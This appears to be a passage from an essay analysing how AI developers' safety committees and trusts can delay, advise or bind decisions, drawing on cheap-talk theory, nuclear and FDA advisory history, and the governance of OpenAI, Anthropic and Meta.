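| 4 weeks (*b* = 0.2) | 2 | 27% |
| 6 weeks (*b* = 0.3) | 1 | 0% |

The sceptic is right in this example once the gap reaches five weeks. With a smaller gap, advice helps, and at one week three vague words remove most of the owner's error. But these figures assume the most informative outcome, and there is always another in which the owner ignores every message and the committee has no reason to choose its words carefully. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, notes that communication can break down this way even when both sides want exactly the same thing. The owner's response to the committee's first few reports may therefore matter a lot, because it shows the members whether careful advice is worth writing.

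Outside events can change the gap between what the owner and the committee want. Jain and Roy study a regional manager who wants a bigger factory than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. Good news about demand therefore makes her advice less credible, even if the news and the advice concern different things. In an AI company, news that a rival is about to launch could widen the gap by making the owner less willing to wait while the committee's view stays the same. If the gap grew from one week to two, the owner would learn less from its committee just when it was more tempted to act too soon.

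#### Which advice is believable

A committee known for caution is most believable when it says that little delay is needed. Its advice is also most precise then, because the intervals are shortest at that end of the scale. Similarly, a warning should carry more weight if it comes from a member who usually favours launching. *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the extreme case of an adviser who wants the same action whatever the facts are, and whose advice therefore carries no information. A member who thinks nobody should build frontier models may be right, but the owner learns nothing about the model under review from that member's "no".

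Comparisons can be more credible than absolute claims. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer has no reason to believe praise for either product, since the seller gains from any sale, but can believe the seller about which is better. In his example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both sides. An owner that thinks its committee exaggerates every danger could still ask it to rank the dangers, and fix the worst one first.

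#### What cheap talk leaves out

Committees can often show evidence, which changes the result a great deal. Suppose the committee always wants more delay, can't lie, and can prove what it has found. A committee with the most alarming evidence will show it. One with slightly less alarming evidence will then show that too, so that the owner doesn't mistake its case for a milder one, and so on down the scale, until the owner can take silence to mean there is nothing to report. Sobel explains that this result depends on everyone agreeing about which way the adviser wants to push. If the owner can repeat the committee's test, it doesn't need to trust the committee's motives.

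An ability is easier to prove than the lack of one. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove skill by playing well but can't prove a lack of skill by playing badly, because the listener may suspect it's deliberate. Likewise, testers can show that an AI model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't. Evidence therefore helps a committee persuade the owner more when it is warning of a specific danger than when it has only a general unease.

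The basic model also has only one decision and one adviser. Over several years, an owner can compare a committee's warnings with what happened, although the disasters that matter most are too rare to leave much of a record. With two advisers who know the same facts, an owner can compare their accounts. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which the person being advised punishes any disagreement by choosing an action that both advisers dislike, which can make honesty the best strategy for both. This would be difficult to copy at an AI company, because the obvious response to a disagreement between the committee and the engineers would be to delay the launch, and a cautious committee might welcome that.

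People are also more honest than the theory assumes. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) confirmed in laboratory experiments that less information gets through as the two sides' aims diverge, but found that senders consistently revealed more than the theory predicted. Finally, the model leaves out the audience, but in real life other people may hear the advice, and the owner may care what they think.

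### Nuclear advisers, 1945 to 1957

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise on the atomic bomb. Its Scientific Panel consisted of the physicists Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning. Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, argued in a report of 11 June that a surprise attack would start an arms race and damage the chances of international control. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first.

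Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson. On 16 June the Scientific Panel advised that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. It added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems.

The panel's advice matched what the government was already planning, so it shows little about whether advice can influence a decision. The Franck Report is a better test, and it changed nothing. It may have failed to persuade the decision-makers, or it may never have reached them. The scientists who wrote it had no right to a reply, and secrecy prevented them from appealing to Congress or the public, who could read the report only after the war.

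In 1949, advisers in a much better position still failed to stop a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had created a General Advisory Committee for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of nuclear weapons and reactors. Oppenheimer chaired it. The committee met to consider the proposal at the end of October, after the first Soviet atomic test, and all eight members present opposed it. Six thought the United States should never make such a weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the country to invite others to join it in renouncing the bomb.

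The commission voted three to two against the programme. Lewis Strauss, one of the two in favour, lobbied for it, as did the physicist Edward Teller, senior members of Congress and the military. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met the three officials he had asked to study the matter. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, they said it could, and he decided within minutes to go ahead.

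Truman knew far less physics than his advisers, which is a reason to defer to them in the first half of Aghion and Tirole's account, but he didn't share their aims. They thought the weapon's unlimited power made it morally unacceptable, while he worried about facing a Soviet hydrogen bomb without having one. He also had other experts. Truman could accept everything the committee knew about the technical difficulties and still reject its conclusion. The technical doubts were well founded, since the design under discussion in 1949 didn't work, and Teller and Stanislaw Ulam didn't find a better one until 1951.

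Publicity didn't help the committee either. In November 1949 a senator mentioned the secret project on television, and the debate that followed increased the pressure to build the bomb. Oppenheimer and another member, James Conant, considered resigning after Truman's decision but stayed. In 1954 the government's case for revoking Oppenheimer's security clearance included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission based its final decision on his character and associations instead, but future advisers had good reason to fear that their advice could be used against them.

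#### The Fermi reactor

In the next case, the commission ignored its advisers, and Congress later gave them a stronger position. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build the Enrico Fermi plant, an experimental fast breeder reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review the design. In June the committee replied that there wasn't enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

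The commission kept the report confidential and issued a construction permit in August, on the condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before operating the plant. By then one commissioner, Thomas Murray, had told Congress about the advice. Senator Clinton Anderson, a leading member of the committee that supervised the commission, was angry that it had withheld the report. He alerted Michigan's governor, and trade unions challenged the permit.

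The unions eventually lost in the Supreme Court in 1961, and the companies finished the plant. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident showed that the reactor could fail in a way its builders hadn't prevented, but it doesn't prove that the committee had been right about the site.

The advice had a larger effect on the law. In 1957 Congress made the safeguards committee a permanent statutory body, required it to review every application for a power reactor, and made its reports public except where they contained classified information. It also required the commission to hold public hearings. The commission could still reject the committee's advice, but it could no longer skip the review or withhold a civilian report because it was embarrassing. Congress acted because Murray had told people with power over the commission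 about the advice. Members of Congress had also known the advisers' opinion in 1949, but the most influential of them wanted the hydrogen bomb.

### How often the US drug regulator follows advice

Four nuclear reports are too few to estimate how often an owner follows advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more cases because it often asks outside experts for a nonbinding vote on whether it should approve a drug. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the agency's actions agreed with 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%.

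For new drugs, the result depended a great deal on which way the committee voted:

| | After a favourable vote | After an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| FDA followed the vote within a year | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| FDA had followed the vote by November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The lower row leaves out eight votes that were replaced at a later meeting. Six of these were votes against drugs that the committee supported when it voted again, and the FDA approved all six. Counting these, the FDA eventually approved 26 of the 66 drugs (39%) that a committee had first voted against.

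A vote against a drug therefore predicted a delay much better than it predicted a permanent refusal. When approval followed, it took a median of 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. A company might have used those two years to produce better evidence, in which case the FDA had good reason to change its mind and wasn't simply overruling the committee. But it usually approved the drug without asking the committee to review the new data.

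An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2019) covered 2008 to 2015 and found disagreement in 22% of cases, counting only what the FDA did within a year. In those cases, the agency was more often the stricter side. This contradicts a simple version of the sceptic's claim, that whoever has the final say always wants to go ahead. The FDA earns no profit from a drug and gets much of the blame if one kills people. An AI company has nearly the opposite incentives, so it would probably ignore cautious advice more often.

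Neither study can show how many decisions the votes changed. Daval and colleagues suggest that the agency may find its advisers convincing, that the advisers may correctly predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the agency may arrange the meeting to favour the result it wants. It can do that through the question, which it writes and which varies widely in wording between meetings, or by adding voting members for a single meeting. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, explain that such members join because their expertise is relevant, but that little is known about their part in the decisions.

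The FDA can avoid unwelcome advice most easily by not asking for it. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. One study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees had reviewed over half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. In the same year, the FDA authorised a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population without returning to the committee that had declined to endorse it a few months earlier. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, concludes that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids recalling them before a controversial reversal. The counts alone don't establish this, because the expense of meetings and the pandemic's disruption of the agency's work could also explain the decline. Still, a rate of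 88% is weak evidence that an owner respects advice if the owner chooses which cases go to the committee.

Ignoring a public vote can hurt the decision-maker, though. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. Three of the advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of Daval and colleagues' study. The approval stood, but it damaged the agency's reputation, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later restricted payment for the drug to patients in clinical trials. Medicare made its own judgment, based largely on the same weak trial results that had worried the committee. Because the meeting was public, anyone deciding whether to pay for the drug or prescribe it could read the objections.

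### Axon's drones

Axon's ethics board got the result it wanted in 2022, but broke up in the process. A majority of its members had advised against even a limited police trial of taser drones. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced taser drones for schools. The members objected publicly, and within days Axon paused the project and nine of them resigned.

It is hard to say how much the resignations contributed to the pause, because the two came so close together and many people outside the board were also appalled by the idea of armed drones in classrooms. But reporters and customers learned from the board's objection that people who knew the company well, and had agreed to help it, thought the plan was dangerous. Public criticism led Axon to pause the plan in less than a week, after private advice had failed to stop it.

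Later that year Axon set up a new advisory council. According to Schuett and colleagues, it gives feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". A company can therefore retreat on one product and still end up with a committee that is less likely to challenge it. The case also offers little guidance for an unannounced AI project, because Axon announced its plan itself.

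### Making it costly to ignore advice

These cases suggest that an owner will sometimes follow advice it dislikes because ignoring it would cause trouble. Let *G* be what the owner gains by ignoring the advice, *q* the chance that other people find out, and *R* what the owner loses if they do. An owner that cares only about this calculation follows the advice when

*qR* > *G*.

Suppose *R* is 100. If the advice is public and *q* is 0.9, the owner follows it unless refusing would gain it more than 90. If secrecy reduces *q* to 0.05, the owner refuses whenever it would gain more than 5. The committee's members, evidence and arguments could be identical in both cases. Advice has more force when something makes discovery more likely or increases the loss that follows, and secret AI work weakens some of these factors much more than others.

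**Publication** raises *q* directly. Without revealing dangerous details, the committee could announce that it advised against a step on a certain date, that the owner went ahead, and how many of its members objected. Even this may be impossible if the project's existence is secret. The committee could then report to a few legislators or officials with security clearance and the power to act. The hydrogen bomb shows the weakness of this arrangement, since people with clearance may be even keener on the project than the owner is. The public may be keen too, so a committee shouldn't assume that publicity will always favour caution.

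Resignation can be more convincing than a statement because the member gives something up. Sobel explains that a costly signal can reveal information when words alone can't, provided that someone who is bluffing would lose more by sending it. A member who gives up real influence over a project must be seriously worried about it. The signal is weaker from someone with a busy career elsewhere who was tired of the meetings. Each member can also resign only once, and the owner may appoint a more agreeable replacement. In secret work, outsiders may learn that a member has left but not why. A committee could agree beforehand that anyone who leaves may say publicly whether the reason was an unresolved safety objection, without revealing what it was.

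**Pressure from staff** is less affected by secrecy than outside pressure, because staff are already inside the project. An AI company depends on a fairly small number of researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. Schuett and colleagues point out that employees can threaten to leave if a company violates its principles, but they first have to know that the committee objected. The owner could promise to show everyone working on a model the committee's advice about it, with sensitive parts removed. A very secret project would probably limit this by telling each team only what it needs to know. In July 1945, some 70 scientists on the atomic bomb project signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking Truman to hold back from using the bomb. It didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the signatories had no practical way to stop work that was almost finished. Staff who fear losing a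 race may also side with the owner.

**Investors** are less reliable allies, since many of them want the launch as much as the owner does. They may become cautious if a warning suggests lawsuits, a regulator's investigation or the loss of large customers. A company can show confidential advice to its main investors under a promise of secrecy, without publishing it. But investors worry mainly about the company's own losses, and if the owner is a state, it has no investors.

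A written warning can also create legal risk. If people harmed in an accident sue, the company will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable when its own committee had warned of it in writing. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be personally liable if they knowingly ignore clear warning signs, although such cases are difficult to win. Keeping a warning secret protects a company less from lawsuits than from the press, because courts can obtain documents that the public can't. In the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee had to testify about how the committee worked.

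Legal risk, however, depends on someone surviving to sue, a court being able to trace the harm to the decision, and the company having enough money to pay. It is therefore most useful against moderate accidents and least useful against a catastrophe. A state can often claim immunity or keep the evidence secret. Fear of lawsuits may also lead a company to ask for advice by telephone, or to have its lawyers commission the advice so that it can claim confidentiality in court. The committee should insist on giving important advice in writing and keep its own copy.

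**A duty to answer** requires the owner to reply by a deadline, say whether it accepts each recommendation, and give reasons for any refusal. This addresses the easiest way to ignore advice, which is to say nothing. Schuett and colleagues think advice works better if the committee can speak directly to the board, ideally to a group of directors responsible for risk. If those directors also have to sign the reply, they can't later claim that management never told them about the advice.

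American nuclear weapons plants already work under such a rule. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the energy secretary on the plants' safety. The secretary can reject the board's formal recommendations but has to respond in writing by a deadline and publish the response, apart from classified material. If the board repeats a rejected recommendation, the secretary must explain the final decision to Congress.

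Requiring the owner to reply in writing is probably the channel that carries over best to secret AI work, because the reply is useful even if only a few people are allowed to read it. Suppose a committee asks for monitoring on every internal test of a model, and the owner refuses because it would slow the work by a week. The owner has to put that reason in writing, and an engineer may point out that the monitors could run on the riskiest tests without any delay. The owner can still refuse, but someone must write down why a week mattered more than the danger, knowing that a court, a successor or a better-informed committee may one day read it.

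## Giving a committee power to delay, forbid or appoint

An owner that has to answer its committee in writing can still reject its advice. Removing that choice takes a legal document that sets out the committee's power. Somebody must also be able to go to court if the owner ignores the document, and the owner must not be able to rewrite it alone.

### The legal instruments

| Instrument | What it can do | Who can usually sue | Who can change it |
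|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Require consent before a listed step | The parties | The parties, by agreement |
| Company charter | Attach the right to elect directors to a special share | Shareholders | The board and shareholders, often with the consent of whoever holds the special share |
| Trust | Hold that share for a stated purpose | Whoever the trust document names | Whoever the trust document names |
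| Settlement with a public authority | Make promises a condition of official permission | The authority | The authority and the company |
| Statute | Bind companies that never agreed | A regulator, or people the law names | The legislature |

A contract is the quickest way to give a committee one of these powers. If the owner breaks its promise, a court can order it to comply or to pay damages. Damages are little use after a dangerous release, so someone has to ask for the order before the launch. A committee usually can't do this itself because it isn't a legal entity, so a foundation or a company has to sign the contract and sue on its behalf. Contracts that limit what directors can decide may also conflict with company law. After a court held that one such agreement took too much power from a company's directors, Delaware changed its law in 2024 to let companies promise shareholders a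 say in board decisions. A committee's contract is therefore more likely to be enforceable if the foundation or company that signs it owns shares.

A charter right to elect directors is harder to ignore. If the company refuses to seat the person elected, a court can rule on who holds the seat, and the shareholder doesn't have to prove that the company has harmed anyone.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside their shareholders' returns. This allows directors to put safety first, but it doesn't let the public force them to. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a corporation's directors. In Delaware, shareholders who sue over how directors balanced these interests must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least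 $2 million if that is less. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, 2% was worth about $19 billion. The company's listing in November lowered the requirement to $2 million, but anyone who sues must still be a shareholder, and probably bought the shares to make money.

A trust has a similar problem. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so the trust document has to name someone to enforce it. The company's outside lawyers described their design in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes them as saying that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The people who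 can sue the trustees for being too lax are therefore mostly people who benefit from that laxness.

A settlement lets someone outside the company enforce its promises. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, and it made 20 concessions to get their agreement. An attorney general can act on a broken promise without owning shares. But attorneys general have many other cases, leave office, and can agree to new terms. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask them to modify the agreement if it hindered a stock market listing.

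A legislature can give a committee power directly, or it can make a company's own safety policy enforceable, as California's AI safety law, SB 53, does. OpenAI risks penalties if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 partly to comply with that law. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework is weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. For example, the newer framework largely covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, while the older one also covers models that only its staff use. A company that decides what goes into the enforceable document can leave out its more demanding promises.

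### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee could at first only make recommendations. OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024 that the committee would spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards and then advise the full board. Six of its nine original members worked for OpenAI, including chief executive Sam Altman and the chief scientist.

The review led to a different committee in September 2024, chaired by Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all OpenAI directors. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee gained the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. But it was to oversee launches "along with the full board", so it is unclear who would prevail if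 the committee wanted to delay a launch and the board did not.

The agreements of October 2025 made the committee's position more secure. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the committee now belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that it can do this even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). If so, their main effect was to stop OpenAI from taking those powers back.

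According to the agreements, the committee may require changes and also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. If the committee didn't answer, a release would have to wait under a right of approval but could go ahead under a right to require changes. It is unclear which applies, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract. It also hasn't published its definition of "safety and security". The agreements mention releases explicitly, but it is uncertain whether the committee could also have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

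#### Has the committee used its power?

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath in Musk v. Altman, and he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. The committee's requests for more data had also caused other delays.

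This is the best evidence so far that an AI company's oversight committee has delayed anything. It doesn't show which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the company changed in the meantime. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee objects only when management already partly agrees.

The number of formal delays is also a poor measure of the committee's influence. Suppose an extra safety test takes one week and a delay imposed by the committee takes ten weeks. If the developer thinks the committee is more than 10% likely to delay an untested model, running the test first saves time on average. A committee expected to be strict might therefore change how the company tests every model without ever having to delay one, and its record would look the same as a timid committee's. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if OpenAI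 published what the committee asked for in each review and how the plans changed.

Kolter testified before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it judged to have critical cyber capabilities, so his two examples can't show what the committee did about Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for that level before any model reached it, but it hadn't when OpenAI classified Astra as critical. Not For Private Gain thinks OpenAI was improvising its safeguards. A committee that can demand more than the written thresholds is most useful in such a case, because the written rules don't yet cover the model's capabilities.

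Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Management can shelve a model without the committee, so this decision alone isn't evidence that the committee used its power. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's oversight is in addition to that process.

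#### Directors on both sides

If OpenAI released a model over the committee's objection, the Foundation could presumably sue under its contract with the company. It could also use its special shares to replace the company's directors. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to sue a company they help run, or dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreements protect the mission better than earlier proposals did, but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

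David Vélez and Robin Vince, who were OpenAI's two newest directors when Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. This gives them a business reason to want its next model, though they may still be excellent directors.

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. It had not named one when the review came out. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board later in September and became a non-voting observer of the company's board. This appears to meet the requirement. If nobody else has joined or left, nine of eleven directors still sit on both boards.

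Christiano's appointment probably helps Kolter more in the committee's discussions than in its votes. Kolter now has a colleague who knows the technical subject and doesn't also have to run the business, so he no longer has to raise every awkward question alone. But on the four-member committee that O'Brien described, the three members who also serve on the company's board could outvote Kolter.

The attorneys general don't have this conflict. OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly, and California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But they need to know when the company has overridden the committee. It would help to require the chair to inform both attorneys general within a few days whenever the company rejects a committee decision or delays carrying it out.

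### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust holds a single share, called Class T, that can't earn any money but lets the trustees elect and remove members of the company's board of directors. The trust should have five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Terms last one year, so a trustee who wants to stay has to keep the support of the others. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the original group. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, the new member.

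The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests he was a lenient trustee, but a rule against owning shares doesn't stop trustees from hoping for a well-paid job at the company. Banning them from working there for two or three years after they leave the trust would remove that incentive, although it might put off some good candidates. Such candidates are scarce. Christiano, for example, was one of Anthropic's first trustees and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

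#### Four directors out of seven

The trust has the right to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board just before the listing. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. If they split evenly, the chief executive broke the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had lost its majority because it was slow to use its main power. Its directors don't have to vote together, so the vacancy may have changed nothing, but a trust with such a narrow majority should have a replacement ready.

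The trust's board majority may be less secure than it sounds, based on the prospectus for the November listing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says that the trust can elect and remove directors who make up a majority of the board. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says that the trust elects three directors and nominates a fourth, who can't join or leave the board without the consent of its nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Head Topics uses AI to compile summaries of other outlets' reports, so this is weak evidence. If it is right, the founders could block the trust's choice of a fourth director, and the trust would control only three of the seven seats on its own, which is less than a majority.

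The founders have a separate source of power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they hold one special share through a company called Founder LLC, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four of the seven founders can therefore choose who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't fill.

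This arrangement protects the company from impatient investors, which helps the trust as long as the founders and trustees agree, but it doesn't help the trustees in a dispute with the founders.

#### Changing the trust

Anthropic left the trust open to change so that it could correct mistakes in an untested design. In its 2023 account, it expected most changes to have the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise as the trust gained power.

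Anthropic did not say how large a supermajority is needed to change the trust. If it is 75%, and the founders' special share counts in the vote, nobody could change the trust without the founders. With the founders' support, a change would need another 24.9 percentage points from investors, or about half of the votes held by ordinary shareholders. At 85%, it would need about 70% of those votes. Before the listing, a few large investors might have been able to reach the threshold together. Now the founders may be able to block anyone else from changing the trust, and would have the most influence over any attempt to end it.

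Loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the override mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public at the time. The voting agreement might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Outsiders would need both documents to judge the trustees' independence properly.

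#### From trustee to model

Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. NDTV Profit notes that the trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. They would first have to hear about the release, then persuade the directors they have elected to vote against it. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who would have to learn the facts before voting. This could easily take weeks even if everyone worked quickly, and the release might be only days away.

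It isn't clear that the board would decide about the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that Anthropic's trust can block important decisions. Anthropic itself describes a weaker power, saying that the company must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. Loops gives two examples, handing over a sufficiently capable model and selling a majority of the shares. The trustees can then try to stop the action through their directors, which can amount to blocking it only if the notice comes early enough and the directors agree.

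Appointing directors is therefore a poor way to stop a particular launch. It is useful because it affects who runs the company years before a dangerous decision comes up. A chief executive who depends on a board chosen mostly by the trust has a reason to avoid proposing things the trust would strongly oppose. To cover urgent cases, Anthropic could also give the trustees a right to delay a release for 30 days, which would be long enough for the board to hear their objections and vote.

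### Meta's binding rulings on single posts

Meta's Oversight Board is also funded through a trust, which Meta set up in 2019 with $130 million. The trust owns a limited liability company that employs the board's staff. The trustees manage the money and the institution, and the board's members decide the cases, so the people who can rule against Meta are not its employees.

Meta has promised to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to the company's policies, but Meta only has to respond publicly. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol, but said the suspension could not be open-ended. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook set the suspension at two years.

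The Oversight Board's binding power covers the decisions that matter least to Meta. The board decides dozens of cases a year from hundreds of thousands of appeals, and restoring one post has almost no effect on the company. Meta still makes the final decision on new policies, which can affect billions of posts. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, without saying what it had done to study their effect on human rights.

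Meta and the board both track how many recommendations the company carries out. A high percentage would be encouraging, but the count gives a clearer sentence in a rulebook the same weight as a change to the system that ranks everyone's posts. It also leaves out changes that Meta never brought to the board. An AI company could similarly make a committee look more powerful than it is by giving it a binding say over whether to close one abusive customer's account, but only an advisory role in deciding whether to release the model.

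If Meta's Oversight Board rules that a post should be restored and Meta leaves it down, the user probably can't sue, because Meta promised the board, not the user, that it would comply. Meta obeys mainly because defying its own board over one post would cause more trouble than the post is worth. A delayed AI model could be worth billions, so a committee's power to delay one would need much stronger legal protection.

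### An expert board for a government project

A state that built transformative AI itself would be both its developer and its owner. For *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts and drew up seven safety features to use if the US government brought AGI development into a single project. She does not argue for or against such a project. One feature is a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, especially whether to train a new model or give a system wider permissions.

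Developers would have to present a safety case at formal checkpoints before going on to the next stage, and work would stop if they had none. The board would also limit how much authority AI systems could have when they help with AI research. Both decisions come before release, so they cover the start of training and internal use, which the public terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements address vaguely or not at all.

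The power to approve is of little use to a board that rarely has a reason to use it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever effective compute grows by a set factor. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as additional chips. In the company frameworks she compares, OpenAI called for new tests after every doubling, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. She also wants reports to start well before a model becomes unacceptably dangerous, so that the board has time to think.

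Some emergencies need a response before a board can meet. Under her plan, both technical staff and leaders could pause the project. This suggests a sensible arrangement in which an engineer can stop a run at night but only the board can restart it. A mistaken pause would then delay the work by a few days, and one person who wrongly thought a dangerous run was safe couldn't restart it.

Authority from Congress would protect the board better than a promise by the president or the project's director, but the board would still depend on the executive branch to obey it. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies despite laws meant to protect them, and a president who wanted to move quickly might try to do the same to this board. If officials went ahead without the board's approval, everyone who knew might be sworn to secrecy, and courts are often reluctant to intervene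 in national security matters.

Control over money might be more dependable. Congress could bar the use of public funds for a large training run until the board has certified the safety case. Finance officials, contractors and auditors would then each have a legal reason to ask for the certificate. This wouldn't stop a government willing to break the law openly, but more people would have to go along with the violation.

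It would also be hard to find technical experts for the board who understand the danger and have no stake in the outcome. A binding vote makes this problem more serious, because the project can't ignore the board if it is wrong.

### Would an owner accept a committee that matters?

A sceptic could argue that an owner will accept a committee only if it expects the committee to cause little trouble, and that a committee that causes little trouble isn't worth having. On this view, the owner will refuse a strong committee or get rid of it later.

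This assumes that the owner gets nothing in return. Let *F* be what the owner gains by accepting the committee, such as funding or official permission, and *C* the total cost it expects from the committee's decisions. It accepts when

*F* > *C*.

If *F* is zero, the sceptic is right that the owner will accept only a committee that costs it nothing. But suppose a company wants a permission worth 80 and expects the committee to impose three delays that cost 20 each. The company will accept the committee, even though three delays are more than a token restriction, because the permission is worth more than their total cost of 60.

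Getting the owner to obey the committee is harder once the company already has its permission. The owner then obeys a decision only if obeying costs less than *K*, the cost of abolishing or defying the committee. With *K* = 100, it accepts a delay that costs 20 but not one that costs 300 because a rival is about to launch. A committee can therefore be quite effective for years and fail at the decision with the most at stake. Only a higher *K* helps with this, not a stronger vote. *K* is higher if, for instance, an attorney general can sue or abolishing the committee needs many people's consent.

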